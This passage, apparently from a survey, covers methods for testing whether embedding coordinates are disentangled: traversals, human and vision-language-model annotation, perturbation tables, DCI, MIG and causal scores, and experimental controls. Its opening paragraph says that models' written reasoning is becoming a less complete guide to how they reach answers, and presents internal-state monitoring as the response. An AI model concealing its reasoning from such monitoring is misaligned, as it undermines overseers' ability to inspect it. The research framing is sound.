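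Interest in these methods is growing because the text that models write is becoming a less complete guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction, after long aiming to break models down completely into understandable parts. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal states directly.

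## Judging the results by eye

Whatever method decodes an altered embedding, someone has to look at the output and decide what changed. In most papers the evidence is a page of traversals, with one row per coordinate and the authors' description of what each row controls.

Kim and Mnih think that such a page can reveal a failure to disentangle but can't reliably show that one method is better than another. A fair comparison would need traversals for many base examples, random starts and stages of training, and inspecting them all would be slow and subjective. They concede that in 2018 visual inspection was the only option for data without known factors.

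Their position makes sense because a single row of neighbours in which several attributes change can show that a coordinate doesn't control just one attribute, provided that real inputs could have those embeddings. If only one attribute changes along the row, the coordinate may still change several when the test starts from a different base example.

### Which rows reach the page

Ten coordinates, 20 base examples and five training runs give 1,000 rows for a single method. If 1% look clean by accident, those ten rows are enough to fill a page. A model with ten reliably clean coordinates could produce the same page, so readers need to know how the rows were chosen.

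Vemishetty and Arora ran traversals on every coordinate of all their VAEs and say they show some of the more meaningful ones. The rows they show are evidence that some of the models have clean coordinates, but not that clean coordinates are common. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, warn that cherry-picking is more likely when the data has many factors or the model's output is partly random. They recommend using pictures to diagnose failures and to support numerical results, not as the main measure.

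Pictures can also mislead if authors take them only from their best training run, just as scores can when authors drop the worse runs. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, tried to repeat the original β-VAE result, a disentanglement score of 99.2% on simple shapes. They found that the original paper had discarded the worse half of its runs and left the kind of shape out of the scoring, and had mentioned both only in an appendix. Their own β-VAEs with the same β averaged 89.1% with the kind of shape left out and 74.5% with it included.

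The coordinates have no fixed order, so coordinate 3 may control size in one run and brightness in the next. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) therefore matches up the coordinates before combining results from several runs. Without this step, pooling the results for "coordinate 3" would make a set of disentangled models look entangled.

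Separating the search for interesting cases from the test also helps. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, inspected roughly 2,000 features inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They kept a case if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. In ten experiments, they then made the change across a grid of prompts and random seeds and reported how often it worked. Another search might have found different cases, but these success rates include the failures.

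### Naming and noticing changes

People usually name a coordinate after seeing its traversal, and they can easily find a plausible name. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked students to label the coordinates of models that draw handwritten digits. For one coordinate of a model trained with digit labels, the students independently wrote "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all describe a slant or a turn. For one coordinate of a model trained without labels, they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Someone who asked only the first of those students would have recorded the coordinate as "thickness" and missed the disagreement.

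Most of the students couldn't label the plain autoencoder, but it still received the names "thickness", "rotate" and "stretch", each from one person. These names sound as convincing as the others, and only the lack of agreement shows that they are unreliable. A stricter check is to write down what changing the coordinate should do, change it in new base examples, and have someone who doesn't know the prediction record what changed.

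The layout of a traversal affects what people notice. In another part of the study, participants struggled when a shape moved sideways, along the row of pictures, but were almost always right when it moved up or down. Ross and colleagues also let users overlay two pictures, which helped people in early trials make fine adjustments.

Observers can also miss a change because they are looking for a different one. Mazur and colleagues strengthened features for red in prompts that described a red object and a blue one, to see whether the blue object would turn red. It did in 25% of the images. In 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead, which a tester who checked only the object would have missed.

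Their labelling procedure guards against several of these errors. Annotators saw the prompt, the original image and the altered image, but not which change had produced it. They answered one question from a list of answers fixed in advance, and the images came in shuffled order. On the five experiments with three annotators, the agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's κ, was between 0.71 and 0.80. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

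κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators were therefore fairly consistent, but a fixed list of answers can still leave out an effect nobody anticipated. One remedy is to have a few people describe some of the pairs in their own words before anyone writes the list.

### Rebuilding a picture or guessing one coordinate

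In their main experiments, Ross and colleagues tested whether people can learn what a generator's coordinates do. They compared three generators with five coordinates each. One used the true factors as its coordinates, so it was perfectly disentangled. The others were a plain autoencoder, which mixed the factors heavily, and a VAE, which separated some of them.

The generators drew either shapes from dSprites, the image set on which Higgins and colleagues trained the β-VAE, or curves from a set called Sinelines. Each curve is a straight line plus a wave:

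xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the slope z₁, the height z₂, and the wave's amplitude z₃, frequency z₄ and phase z₅.

In the rebuilding task, participants saw a picture and a target and moved five sliders, one per coordinate, until the picture matched the target by at least 90%. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds. In the guessing task, they saw one picture and had to say whether one coordinate was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either traversals of that coordinate or sets of examples with low, medium and high values.

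Two data sets and three tasks (rebuilding, guessing from traversals and guessing from example sets) made six conditions. Each had 15 participants, recruited online, who tried all three generators in random order.

| Task | Data | True factors | VAE | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding: share of targets matched | dSprites | .75 | .51 | .15 |
| | Sinelines | .83 | .63 | .34 |
| Guessing from example sets: share correct | dSprites | .75 | – | .61 |
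| | Sinelines | .65 | – | .81 |

The rebuilding task clearly separated the true-factor generator from the autoencoder on both data sets, but the guessing task did not, with either kind of help. Ross and colleagues set a strict significance threshold because they ran 435 statistical tests, and no difference in the guessing task met it. The autoencoder's lead in that task on Sinelines (p = 0.003) may therefore be partly luck, but a good test of understanding shouldn't come close to favouring the wrong model.

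Some of the guessing questions were an unfair test of the true-factor generator. Rotation and phase wrap around, so a "low" value near 0 and a "high" value near a full turn look almost the same. Accuracy on these coordinates was close to the one in three expected by chance. In the formula for the curves, changing the frequency or phase also has little effect when the amplitude z₃ is near zero, even though each has its own coordinate. Even a perfectly disentangled generator can therefore produce a row in which nothing seems to change.

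The autoencoder had an accidental advantage on Sinelines because its high and low examples sometimes varied so little that participants could match the picture to the right set at a glance. One participant first formed hypotheses about what the coordinates meant but found them irrelevant to the answers. Another described "blind trust" in "visual matching".

Matching is a poor test of disentanglement, as Code B shows. This code stores the sum and difference of size and brightness. Anyone can learn that a high u means a large, bright object and then answer every question about u correctly. The task measures whether a coordinate has a recognisable look, which an entangled coordinate can also have. Rebuilding is harder with such a code, because changing size alone requires moving both sliders. One participant was confused by something similar in the VAE for shapes, where two sliders moved the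 object diagonally.

Participants could also rebuild a target without understanding the sliders, by nudging each one and watching the match percentage. This would work best with a generator that can draw only a narrow range of pictures. But the true-factor generator for Sinelines had the highest completion rate even though it could draw every curve in the data exactly. Ross and colleagues also found that people who felt they understood the sliders often knew in advance which one to move and in which direction.

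They repeated the rebuilding task with handwritten digits, whose true factors nobody knows. People matched 38% of the targets with a five-coordinate autoencoder, 62% with a VAE variant trained to make its coordinates independent, and 73% with a version also trained on digit labels. With ten coordinates, they matched 35% using the autoencoder and 71% using the version trained on labels. The true gap is probably larger, because the analysis excluded anyone who failed all seven targets. That rule and other checks removed 58% of the participants who tried the ten-coordinate autoencoder and 12% of those who tried the model trained on labels.

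The rebuilding task needs a generator and a good measure of similarity. Eight of the ten students who thought aloud while working on digits complained that the match percentage didn't fit what they saw. Moving every slider may also be impractical with hundreds of coordinates. The failure of the guessing task shows that predicting a coordinate's value correctly is weak evidence that a person understands the coordinate, or that it carries only one factor. It doesn't show that a specialist can't spot a mixed coordinate in a traversal, because nobody asked the participants to do that.

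### When pictures and scores disagree

Researchers also calculate disentanglement scores from inputs with known factors, and the scores sometimes conflict with the traversals. Fil and colleagues trained models that scored almost perfectly on the measure from the original β-VAE paper. But in the traversals, only about two of the five coordinates they expected seemed well learnt, and even those might have been mixed.

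The score was probably wrong here. It changed with the settings of the measure, even though the models stayed the same. Leaving out the shape factor raised the median score at β = 4 from 77% to 95%. Fil and colleagues found that the score also rose when they averaged over more pairs of images for each decision, which probably lets the classifier exploit slight differences between mixed coordinates. Kim and Mnih found that the measure can also give a perfect score when a factor is missing.

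The traversals are less reliable for counting the well-learnt coordinates, because they start from only a few images and other images might have led to a count of one or three. But a visible mixture of factors in one supported traversal is enough to contradict a nearly perfect score.

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six VAE-based methods on rendered images of a robot arm and calculated five scores for each. They divided each score by the best value any method achieved on that score and added up the results. β-TCVAE came first with 4.71, and DIP-VAE-II came last with 4.02. Yet DIP-VAE-II had promising traversals and used more of its 20 coordinates than any other method. None of the six looked truly disentangled. Abdi and colleagues concluded that the five scores were inadequate.

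The pictures and scores agree more than this suggests. Both indicate that no model was well disentangled, as the highest value on DCI, one of the five scores, was 0.39 out of 1. They differ in how they rank the models, but there is no strong evidence for either ranking. The traversals come from one random image per model, with one choice of training settings for each method. DIP-VAE-II's extra active coordinates could mean that it encodes more information, or that it spreads one factor over several coordinates, which some of the scores penalise.

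The combined score is also sensitive to which scores it includes. Leaving out IRS, another of the five, drops β-TCVAE from first place to fifth, although DIP-VAE-II stays last. On the measure that Kim and Mnih proposed, DIP-VAE-II scored 0.584, almost level with the best method's 0.587. The study shows that a single total can hide disagreement between scores, but it doesn't show that the ranking by eye was correct.

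Pictures and scores agree when the differences are large. Maziarka and colleagues ran traversals on two further image sets, and the encoder trained on many tasks looked best, which matched the scores. On one set, the single-task encoder's traversals changed only the colour of the background wall. The untrained encoder's traversals were the least informative. A person can see differences that large on one page, but Kim and Mnih's objection applies to small differences between two good methods.

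### Vision-language models as readers

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It can answer the same question about each of thousands of decoded pictures, which saves people the work of a large comparison, but its answers still need to be checked.

Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model to discover factors in videos, label them, and judge what changed when they swapped coordinates between embeddings. They compared its labels with human labels on 100 real videos of people talking. The labels agreed on sex in every video, background in 92%, hair colour in 84%, lighting in 72% and shirt colour in 63%. The researchers attribute the low figures partly to ambiguous images, which people also find hard to label.

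Labelling errors cause more trouble when the tester compares two pictures. If the model labels shirt colour correctly 63% of the time and its errors on the two pictures are independent, both labels will be right only about 40% of the time (0.63²), so an unchanged shirt could often seem to change. Errors on two nearly identical pictures will usually be similar, which makes the real problem smaller, but the tester can't tell how much smaller from the accuracy on single pictures.

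Labelling errors affect the ranking of methods less than they affect individual results, because errors that affect every method equally don't change the order. On two synthetic data sets, Barami and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the ranking based on the model's labels and the ranking based on the true ones. This supports using a model to compare methods that differ clearly, but not relying on its result for a single coordinate.

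To test individual verdicts, Mazur and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, the same images, questions and instructions as their annotators. The table shows how often the model agreed with an individual annotator in the five experiments that had three annotators.

| What the reader had to judge | Model and annotator | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat had disappeared | 0.93 | 0.90 |
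| Whether a cat or a dog was present after the change | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Whether the image showed the baseball sense of an ambiguous prompt | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Whether an object had moved to the other side | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether an object was still recognisable as a baseball bat | 0.49 | 0.79 |

In four of the five experiments with more than one annotator, the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The exception was the bat experiment, where annotators no longer recognised a bat in 114 of the altered images, but the model still classified 53 of those as clearly showing one. The measured success rate of that intervention fell from 87.5% to 37.5%. In the experiments with a single annotator, agreement ranged from 0.63 for removing reflections to 0.997 for whether a cat was absent.

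Every comparison between conditions had the same direction under the annotator's labels and the model's, but one was statistically significant only under the annotator's. In that comparison, one way of choosing features destroyed the object less often than another, by 7.9 percentage points under the annotator's labels and 2.5 points under the model's.

*VETO* (2026), a study of how to protect images from AI editing, had five people judge 300 edited images. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of them and Qwen on 71.9%, while two people agreed with each other 82.1% of the time. The figures for the models and for pairs of people aren't directly comparable, because a majority is more reliable than an individual. If each person independently erred on 10% of the images, two people would agree 82% of the time, but each would match the majority, which includes their own vote, about 90% of the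 time. By that estimate, Gemini was slightly worse than a typical participant.

Small changes are harder for models. In *VLM-SubtleBench*, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) asked questions about pairs of very similar images. People answered 95.5% correctly, against 77.8% for the best model, GPT-5-thinking, which is now more than a year old. The paper also tested the older GPT-4o on simple shapes at varying levels of difficulty. When one shape's brightness changed by 5%, GPT-4o did no better than chance, and it needed a change of about 25% to get more than 70% right.

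Newer models have improved, but unevenly. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about what differed between two images. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 89.6% correct. Grok 4.3 got 96.4% of the questions about motion right, but only 15.3% of those about texture and 5.3% of those about noise or resolution. When Grok 4.3 and three small open models got questions about colour casts, lighting, noise or texture wrong, they usually answered that there was no difference.

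Missing a small change makes an embedding look more disentangled than it is. Suppose changing a coordinate increases size noticeably and brightness slightly. A reader that misses the change in brightness will report that only size changed, which is the result expected from a disentangled code. VDiff-Bench doesn't measure the opposite error, reporting a change where there is none, because every pair in it contains a real difference.

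False alarms add up when the tester asks about many factors. If a reader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a change in each of eight unchanged factors, it will report at least one change in 34% of cases. *VETO* gives some evidence that splitting up the question matters. When it asked four separate questions and let any one positive answer decide the result, Qwen's agreement with the majority fell from 71.9% to 56.5%, although Gemini's rose slightly.

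Open questions avoid a fixed list of factors, but models answer them less reliably. In VLM-SubtleBench, another model judged only 43.0% of GPT-5-thinking's free descriptions of the differences to be correct. So models are weakest at finding changes that nobody thought to ask about, and a tester with thousands of pictures would most like help with those.

The wording around the question also affects a model's judgement. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) gave five model judges an invented claim that most people preferred one of two edited images. Every judge's agreement with people fell when the claim favoured the image people had actually rejected, and rose when it favoured the other. A tester therefore shouldn't tell a model judge which factor a coordinate is supposed to control.

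Before using a model as the reader, the tester can give it pairs of images in the same style with known changes, including pairs with no change. The tester can then count the misses and false alarms for each factor to see which answers to trust. For the sixteen objects, the set should include changes of one level in size, in brightness and in both, because a reader that notices changes in size but misses changes in brightness would mistake Code B for Code A.

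## Turning the test into a measurement

If a person or a model can read every factor from a decoded output, a table can replace the page of pictures. The table has a row for each coordinate and a column for each factor.

1. Choose many base examples and decode their unaltered embeddings.
2. Change coordinate i by a fixed share of its spread, decode again, and measure every factor in both outputs.
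3. Record how much each factor k changed, ignoring the sign, and average over the base examples. Call this average Rᵢₖ.
4. Do the same for every other coordinate.

Ignoring the sign keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If the factors have different units, each column should also be divided by the typical difference between two random examples. For a factor with no natural order, such as shape, the entry can be the share of base examples in which it changed. The Cause and Iso scores for language models summarise a similar table.

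Each toy code needs only two rows. The base examples below are the four objects whose size and brightness are each 1 or 2, so every step leads to another of the sixteen objects. The step is √2 in Code B and 1 in the other codes. The last code is the pair (p, q) from the section on coordinates and directions.

| Code | Coordinate changed | Change in size | Change in brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
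| Code A: (s, b) | s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | b | 0 | 1 | |
| Code B: (u, v) | u | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | v | 1 | 1 | |
| (s, 0) | s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | the constant 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| (p, q) = (s + b, b) | p | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| | q | 1 | 1 | |

The score starts from the share of all change that falls on each coordinate's main factor:

share = Σᵢ maxₖ Rᵢₖ / Σᵢₖ Rᵢₖ.

With K factors the share can't fall below 1/K, so the score is (share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which runs from 0 to 1. Code A has a share of 2/2, Code B has 2/4, and (p, q) has 2/3. The code (s, 0) also gets a perfect score, although it omits brightness. This omission shows only in the table's empty brightness column, so the table should always accompany the score.

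### A table for sentences

*Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (Felhi, 2023) fills in such a table for text. Its model stores a sentence in four or eight groups of coordinates. Felhi replaced one group at a time with a new random draw, decoded the sentence before and after, and used a parser to find the subject, verb, direct object and prepositional object. Each entry is the share of sentence pairs in which the words filling that role changed, excluding pairs in which either sentence lacked the role.

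Felhi's score adds up the gaps between the largest and second-largest entries for each of the four roles. It compares entries within each column, so it measures whether each role has one main group, but not whether different roles have different groups. If one coordinate changed both size and brightness and the other changed neither, both columns would have the largest possible gap, but the row-based score above would be 0.

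The same thing happened in the experiment. At β = 0.4, an older type of VAE scored 0.91 and Felhi's model with four groups scored 0.84. But across the four roles, the older VAE had only 1.4 different main coordinates on average, compared with three different main groups in Felhi's model. This is why Felhi reported the count next to the score.

Generated text can also change in ways that don't come from the embedding. Drawing new values for the subject's group turned "a man is playing with his dog" into "a boy is playing in the snow". Felhi explains that the generator has learned to write coherent sentences, so it adapts the roles to one another. The table would look the same if the group encoded both the subject and the setting.

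### Errors in reading the factors

Every entry depends on the method used to read the factors. In nearest-neighbour decoding, the tester reads them from the gallery's labels. A generator's output has no labels, so the tester needs a parser, a classifier or a person to identify them.

Suppose size and brightness each have two values, and a classifier reads each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. An unchanged factor will then seem to change in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, and the classifier will detect a real change in only 82%. Code A's rows become (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82), and its score drops from 1 to 0.64.

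A biased classifier is a bigger problem than a noisy one. If it was trained on photographs in which large objects were nearly always bright, it may use size as a cue for brightness, and its brightness predictions may change whenever size changes. Testing it on real objects that are large and dim would reveal this bias.

Barami and colleagues' swapping method for video automates the whole procedure. They also offer a version that skips decoding. It trains a classifier to predict each factor from the embedding, then checks which coordinates the classifier relies on. The classifier approach is much more common.

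### Scores based on prediction

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. For the disentanglement score, the tester trains a predictor for each factor and records how important each coordinate is to it. Let Pᵢ be the shares of coordinate i's importance that go to the different factors. As the survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) sets out, the coordinate's score is

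Dᵢ = 1 − H_K(Pᵢ),

where H_K is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 (all on one factor) to 1 (spread evenly). The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's importance.

The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no predictor. Mutual information, I(z; v), is the number of bits that a coordinate z reveals about a factor v. For each factor, MIG takes the two most informative coordinates and calculates

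[I(best; v) − I(second best; v)] / H(v),

where H(v) is the number of bits needed to specify the factor, then averages over the factors. In the sixteen-object world H(v) is 2 bits. Code A scores 1. In Code B, u and v each reveal 0.66 bits about size and the same about brightness, so the score is 0.

The code (p, q) shows how such scores can differ from a perturbation table:

| Coordinate | Bits about size | Bits about brightness | Change in size when altered | Change in brightness when altered |
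|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = s + b | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |
| q = b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information identifies q as the clean coordinate, and perturbation identifies p. Both results are correct, because q is the one to use for reading brightness and p is the one to use as a slider for size. DCI with a linear predictor would give the same result as perturbation here, because p appears only in the formula for size, p − q, while q appears in the formulas for both size and brightness.

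MIG also evaluates each coordinate separately, so it misses information that only a combination reveals. For example, a code might have one coordinate for whether an object is large, a second for whether it is bright, and a third for whether the first two agree. The third coordinate depends on both factors but reveals nothing about either on its own, so MIG is a perfect 1. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) shows that some redundant information can also raise a code's MIG.

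Zhang and Sugiyama tested existing scores on codes they built by hand. A rotated code got 0.96 on the original β-VAE score, 0.40 on DCI and 0.17 on MIG. Three other codes that were not modular got a perfect 1.00 on both DCI and MIG. Chance levels also vary, and a random code reached 0.78 on one of their own modularity measures. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) leaves the usual modularity score out of its main ranking because that score has a high chance level.

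Correlation between factors can lower MIG even when the encoder stays the same. In the world of ten objects, each coordinate of Code A carries 0.62 bits about the other factor, so MIG falls from 1 to 0.69. Perturbation still gives a clean result wherever the step leads to a real object, such as from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds this confusion between predictability and disentanglement in several scores. DCI and MIG even changed with the sign of the correlation, especially with few factors. When one factor was a function of two others, leaving it out of the embedding lost no information, but every score changed as it would have if an independent factor had been left out.

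Carbonneau and colleagues use "intervention" for scores that hold some factors of the inputs constant and compare the resulting embeddings, without altering an embedding or decoding anything. The interventional robustness score, for instance, fixes one factor, shuffles the others and measures how far the embedding moves. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) omits this score for simulated physical systems, because changing a cause must also change its effect. Moving a lamp changes the length of a shadow, so a model that represents both correctly would score lower. A perturbation table has the same weakness if the generator has learned how lamp position and shadow length are related.

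Prediction-based scores remain popular because they need only embeddings and labels. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for evaluating embeddings and applies it to heart recordings and scans. The tool's disentanglement test reports DCI, MIG and two similar scores. A separate robustness test adds noise to embeddings, but it measures only how much clustering or prediction worsens. Neither test shows what changing one coordinate would do to a decoded recording.

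### Decoding and encoding again

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, use the model's own encoder to read the decoded picture. Let h(z) be the embedding that results from decoding z and encoding the picture again. Their latent response method has four steps:

1. Draw an embedding z from the target distribution and calculate h(z).
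2. Replace coordinate j with a new random value to get z̃, leaving the others alone.
3. Decode z̃, encode the picture, and get h(z̃).
4. Compare h(z̃) with h(z) to see which coordinates moved.

The response matrix records the average result over many draws:

Mⱼₖ² = ½ × average of (hₖ(z̃) − hₖ(z))².

The factor of ½ is there because two independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2. A diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ near 1 means that the encoder recovers the new value almost perfectly, and an entry near 0 means that it could not detect the change. An off-diagonal entry shows how far coordinate k moved when the tester changed only j. If changing either coordinate moves the other by about the same amount, the two may form a group, like the sine and cosine of an angle.

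This matrix needs no labels, but it can't detect the kind of mixing in Code B. If the generator and encoder undo each other perfectly, changing u produces a picture whose embedding has the new u and the old v. The matrix is then the same as Code A's, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

To bring in the factors, Leeb and colleagues take images that are identical except for one factor c. They then draw the new values of coordinate j only from the embeddings of those images and record how far j itself moves after decoding and re-encoding. If j carries some other factor, it has the same value throughout the set, so nothing changes. The results form a conditioned matrix M*, from which they calculate the causal disentanglement score (CDS):

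CDS = Σⱼ max_c M*_cj / Σ_cj M*_cj.

They rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which makes it the same calculation as the toy score above. Code A gets 1 and Code B gets 0.

They trained β-VAEs with 12 or 24 coordinates on 3D-Shapes, a set of pictures of coloured solids in a room:

| β | CDS, 12 coordinates | DCI, 12 | MIG, 12 | CDS, 24 coordinates | DCI, 24 | MIG, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
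| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

All three scores rise with β, though they are on different scales. DCI is always below CDS, which Leeb and colleagues attribute to coordinates that predict a factor without controlling it. In the 24-coordinate model with β = 4, coordinate 4 helped predict the object's scale. But the response matrix showed that changing coordinate 20 moved coordinate 4, while changing coordinate 4 did not move coordinate 20. Leeb and colleagues conclude that coordinate 20 controls the object's scale, and that coordinate 4 predicts it only because coordinate 20 influences coordinate 4. Coordinate 4 itself is linked to shape.

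This is a good reason not to treat coordinate 4 as a scale slider. It doesn't show that coordinate 20 controls only scale, since they report that changing it also affects shape through coordinate 4. The picture's shape may instead have stayed the same while the encoder partly registered the change in scale as a change in shape. A separate shape classifier could distinguish these two explanations.

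The method depends on the encoder handling generated pictures correctly, even though it was trained on real ones. Leeb and colleagues derive an error term for this and argue that it is small when the pictures are faithful. An encoder that ignores brightness would also miss every change in brightness, even those obvious to a person.

The conditioned matrix doesn't measure how changing a coordinate changes the picture, either. In the code (p, q), p varies among images that differ only in brightness, so M* links p to brightness, even though changing p alone changes only the object's size. The CDS is 0.33, the same as the score from the perturbation table, but the coordinate linked to only one factor is different in each table.

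Missing factors can also inflate CDS. On simple renderings of a robot arm, a β-VAE with β = 8 had a perfect CDS of 1, but a DCI of 0.13 and a MIG of 0.10. Most of its coordinates had probably collapsed, since Leeb and colleagues report that two similar models encoded all their information in a pair of coordinates.

### Scores without labels

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, score a generator by how easily a classifier can predict which coordinate changed. They generate 10,000 pairs of pictures, each from two embeddings that differ in one random coordinate, and subtract one picture in each pair from the other. They train the classifier on 1% of these difference images (10% for faces and chairs). The score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over three repetitions. They keep the training set small because a coordinate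 with a consistent effect should take few examples to recognise.

Across VAEs with many settings, the score correlated at 0.82 with Kim and Mnih's label-based measure on 3D-Shapes and at 0.56 on flat shapes. The weaker result came largely from high-β models that did not encode shape and rotation. These models scored well despite the missing factors because their remaining coordinates were easy to recognise. Without them, the correlation on flat shapes was 0.79.

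A more serious problem is that the score can't rule out a plain rotation. In Code B, changing u moves size and brightness in the same direction, and changing v moves them in opposite directions. A classifier could easily learn the difference, so Code B could score as well as Code A. The correlations suggest that mixed coordinates in trained models usually behave less consistently than Code B's.

Coordinates with no visible effect lower the score, although they do no harm. Zhu and colleagues found that about a third of the coordinates in their models were like this. If 10 of 30 coordinates do nothing, a perfect classifier gets the other 20 right and can only guess among the 10, for an accuracy of 70%. The score is therefore unfair for comparing models with different numbers of active coordinates. Training on the score is also risky. When Zhu and colleagues added it to the training of an existing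 model, the score on flat shapes rose from 59.2 to 65.5, but Kim and Mnih's measure rose only from 91.3 to 91.7.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* instead measures every number in the decoded output, such as the value of a pixel or a spreadsheet column. For each input and coordinate, it runs a traversal, usually of 1,000 steps, and calculates the variance of each output number. It then averages these variances over inputs and training runs to produce a table of coordinates against output numbers. On data about white wine, one coordinate mostly affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide.

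The method then compares the rows. For two rows a and b, the separation is

Σ|aⱼ − bⱼ| / Σ(aⱼ + bⱼ),

which is 1 if the coordinates affect entirely different outputs and 0 if the rows are identical. The full score combines all pairs of rows, and is lower if the coordinates leave many outputs unaffected or if a few coordinates dominate.

However, even a perfectly disentangled code like A can have a low separation, because the measure uses outputs rather than factors. Suppose size affects only the pixels at the rim of a disc, while brightness affects the rim and the centre equally. Code A's rows for (centre, rim) are then (0, 1) and (1, 1), which gives a separation of 1/3. This may be partly why the best scores on real images were only 0.18 for handwritten digits and 0.12 for faces.

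The paper's label-free score rises and falls with two label-based measures on synthetic data, but less closely than the paper reports. On the smaller synthetic set, the β-VAE had the lowest label-free score of six models (0.37) but the third-highest score on Kim and Mnih's measure (0.89). The paper calls its score a non-causal proxy, which seems right. The score is useful for finding coordinates worth testing, but it can't replace a measurement of the factors.

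### Controls

A table or score means little until the tester has ruled out the ways it could arise by accident. A sound report needs at least five controls:

- **Search with the unaltered embedding.** This catches changes that come from the gallery when the search excludes the base example. For the object (1, 1), whose four nearest neighbours tie, size and brightness each differ by 0.5 on average before the tester has changed anything. The tester should report this baseline table next to the real one.
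- **Repeat the test on randomly rotated coordinates.** This catches scores that any axes would have achieved. If Code A's axes are rotated by a random angle, the toy score averages 0.44, so 0.44 would be no evidence of special coordinates in a two-coordinate embedding. Better axes can also raise a poor score. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) recalculates MIG and Kim and Mnih's measure along PCA directions, which raised the scores of one type of VAE considerably more than those of the others.
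- **Use several step sizes.** This catches coordinates that seem inactive because the step was too short, and side effects that appear only because a long step left the region of real embeddings. The range also needs a sensible centre. The paper on feature variance found that traversals centred on each input's own embedding identified active coordinates better than one fixed range for all inputs.
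- **Train the model several times.** This catches lucky and unlucky runs. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a model with a diffusion generator 25 times, changing only the random seeds. DCI ranged from 0.63 to 0.95 and MIG from 0.13 to 0.57, although the models rebuilt images about equally well. A difference of 0.1 in DCI between single runs of two methods would therefore be weak evidence that either method is better.
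- **Show every coordinate.** This catches selective reporting, and it also reveals factors that no coordinate controls and factors that several coordinates share. Even a table of 24 coordinates and six factors fits on one page, so there is little reason to print only the clean rows.
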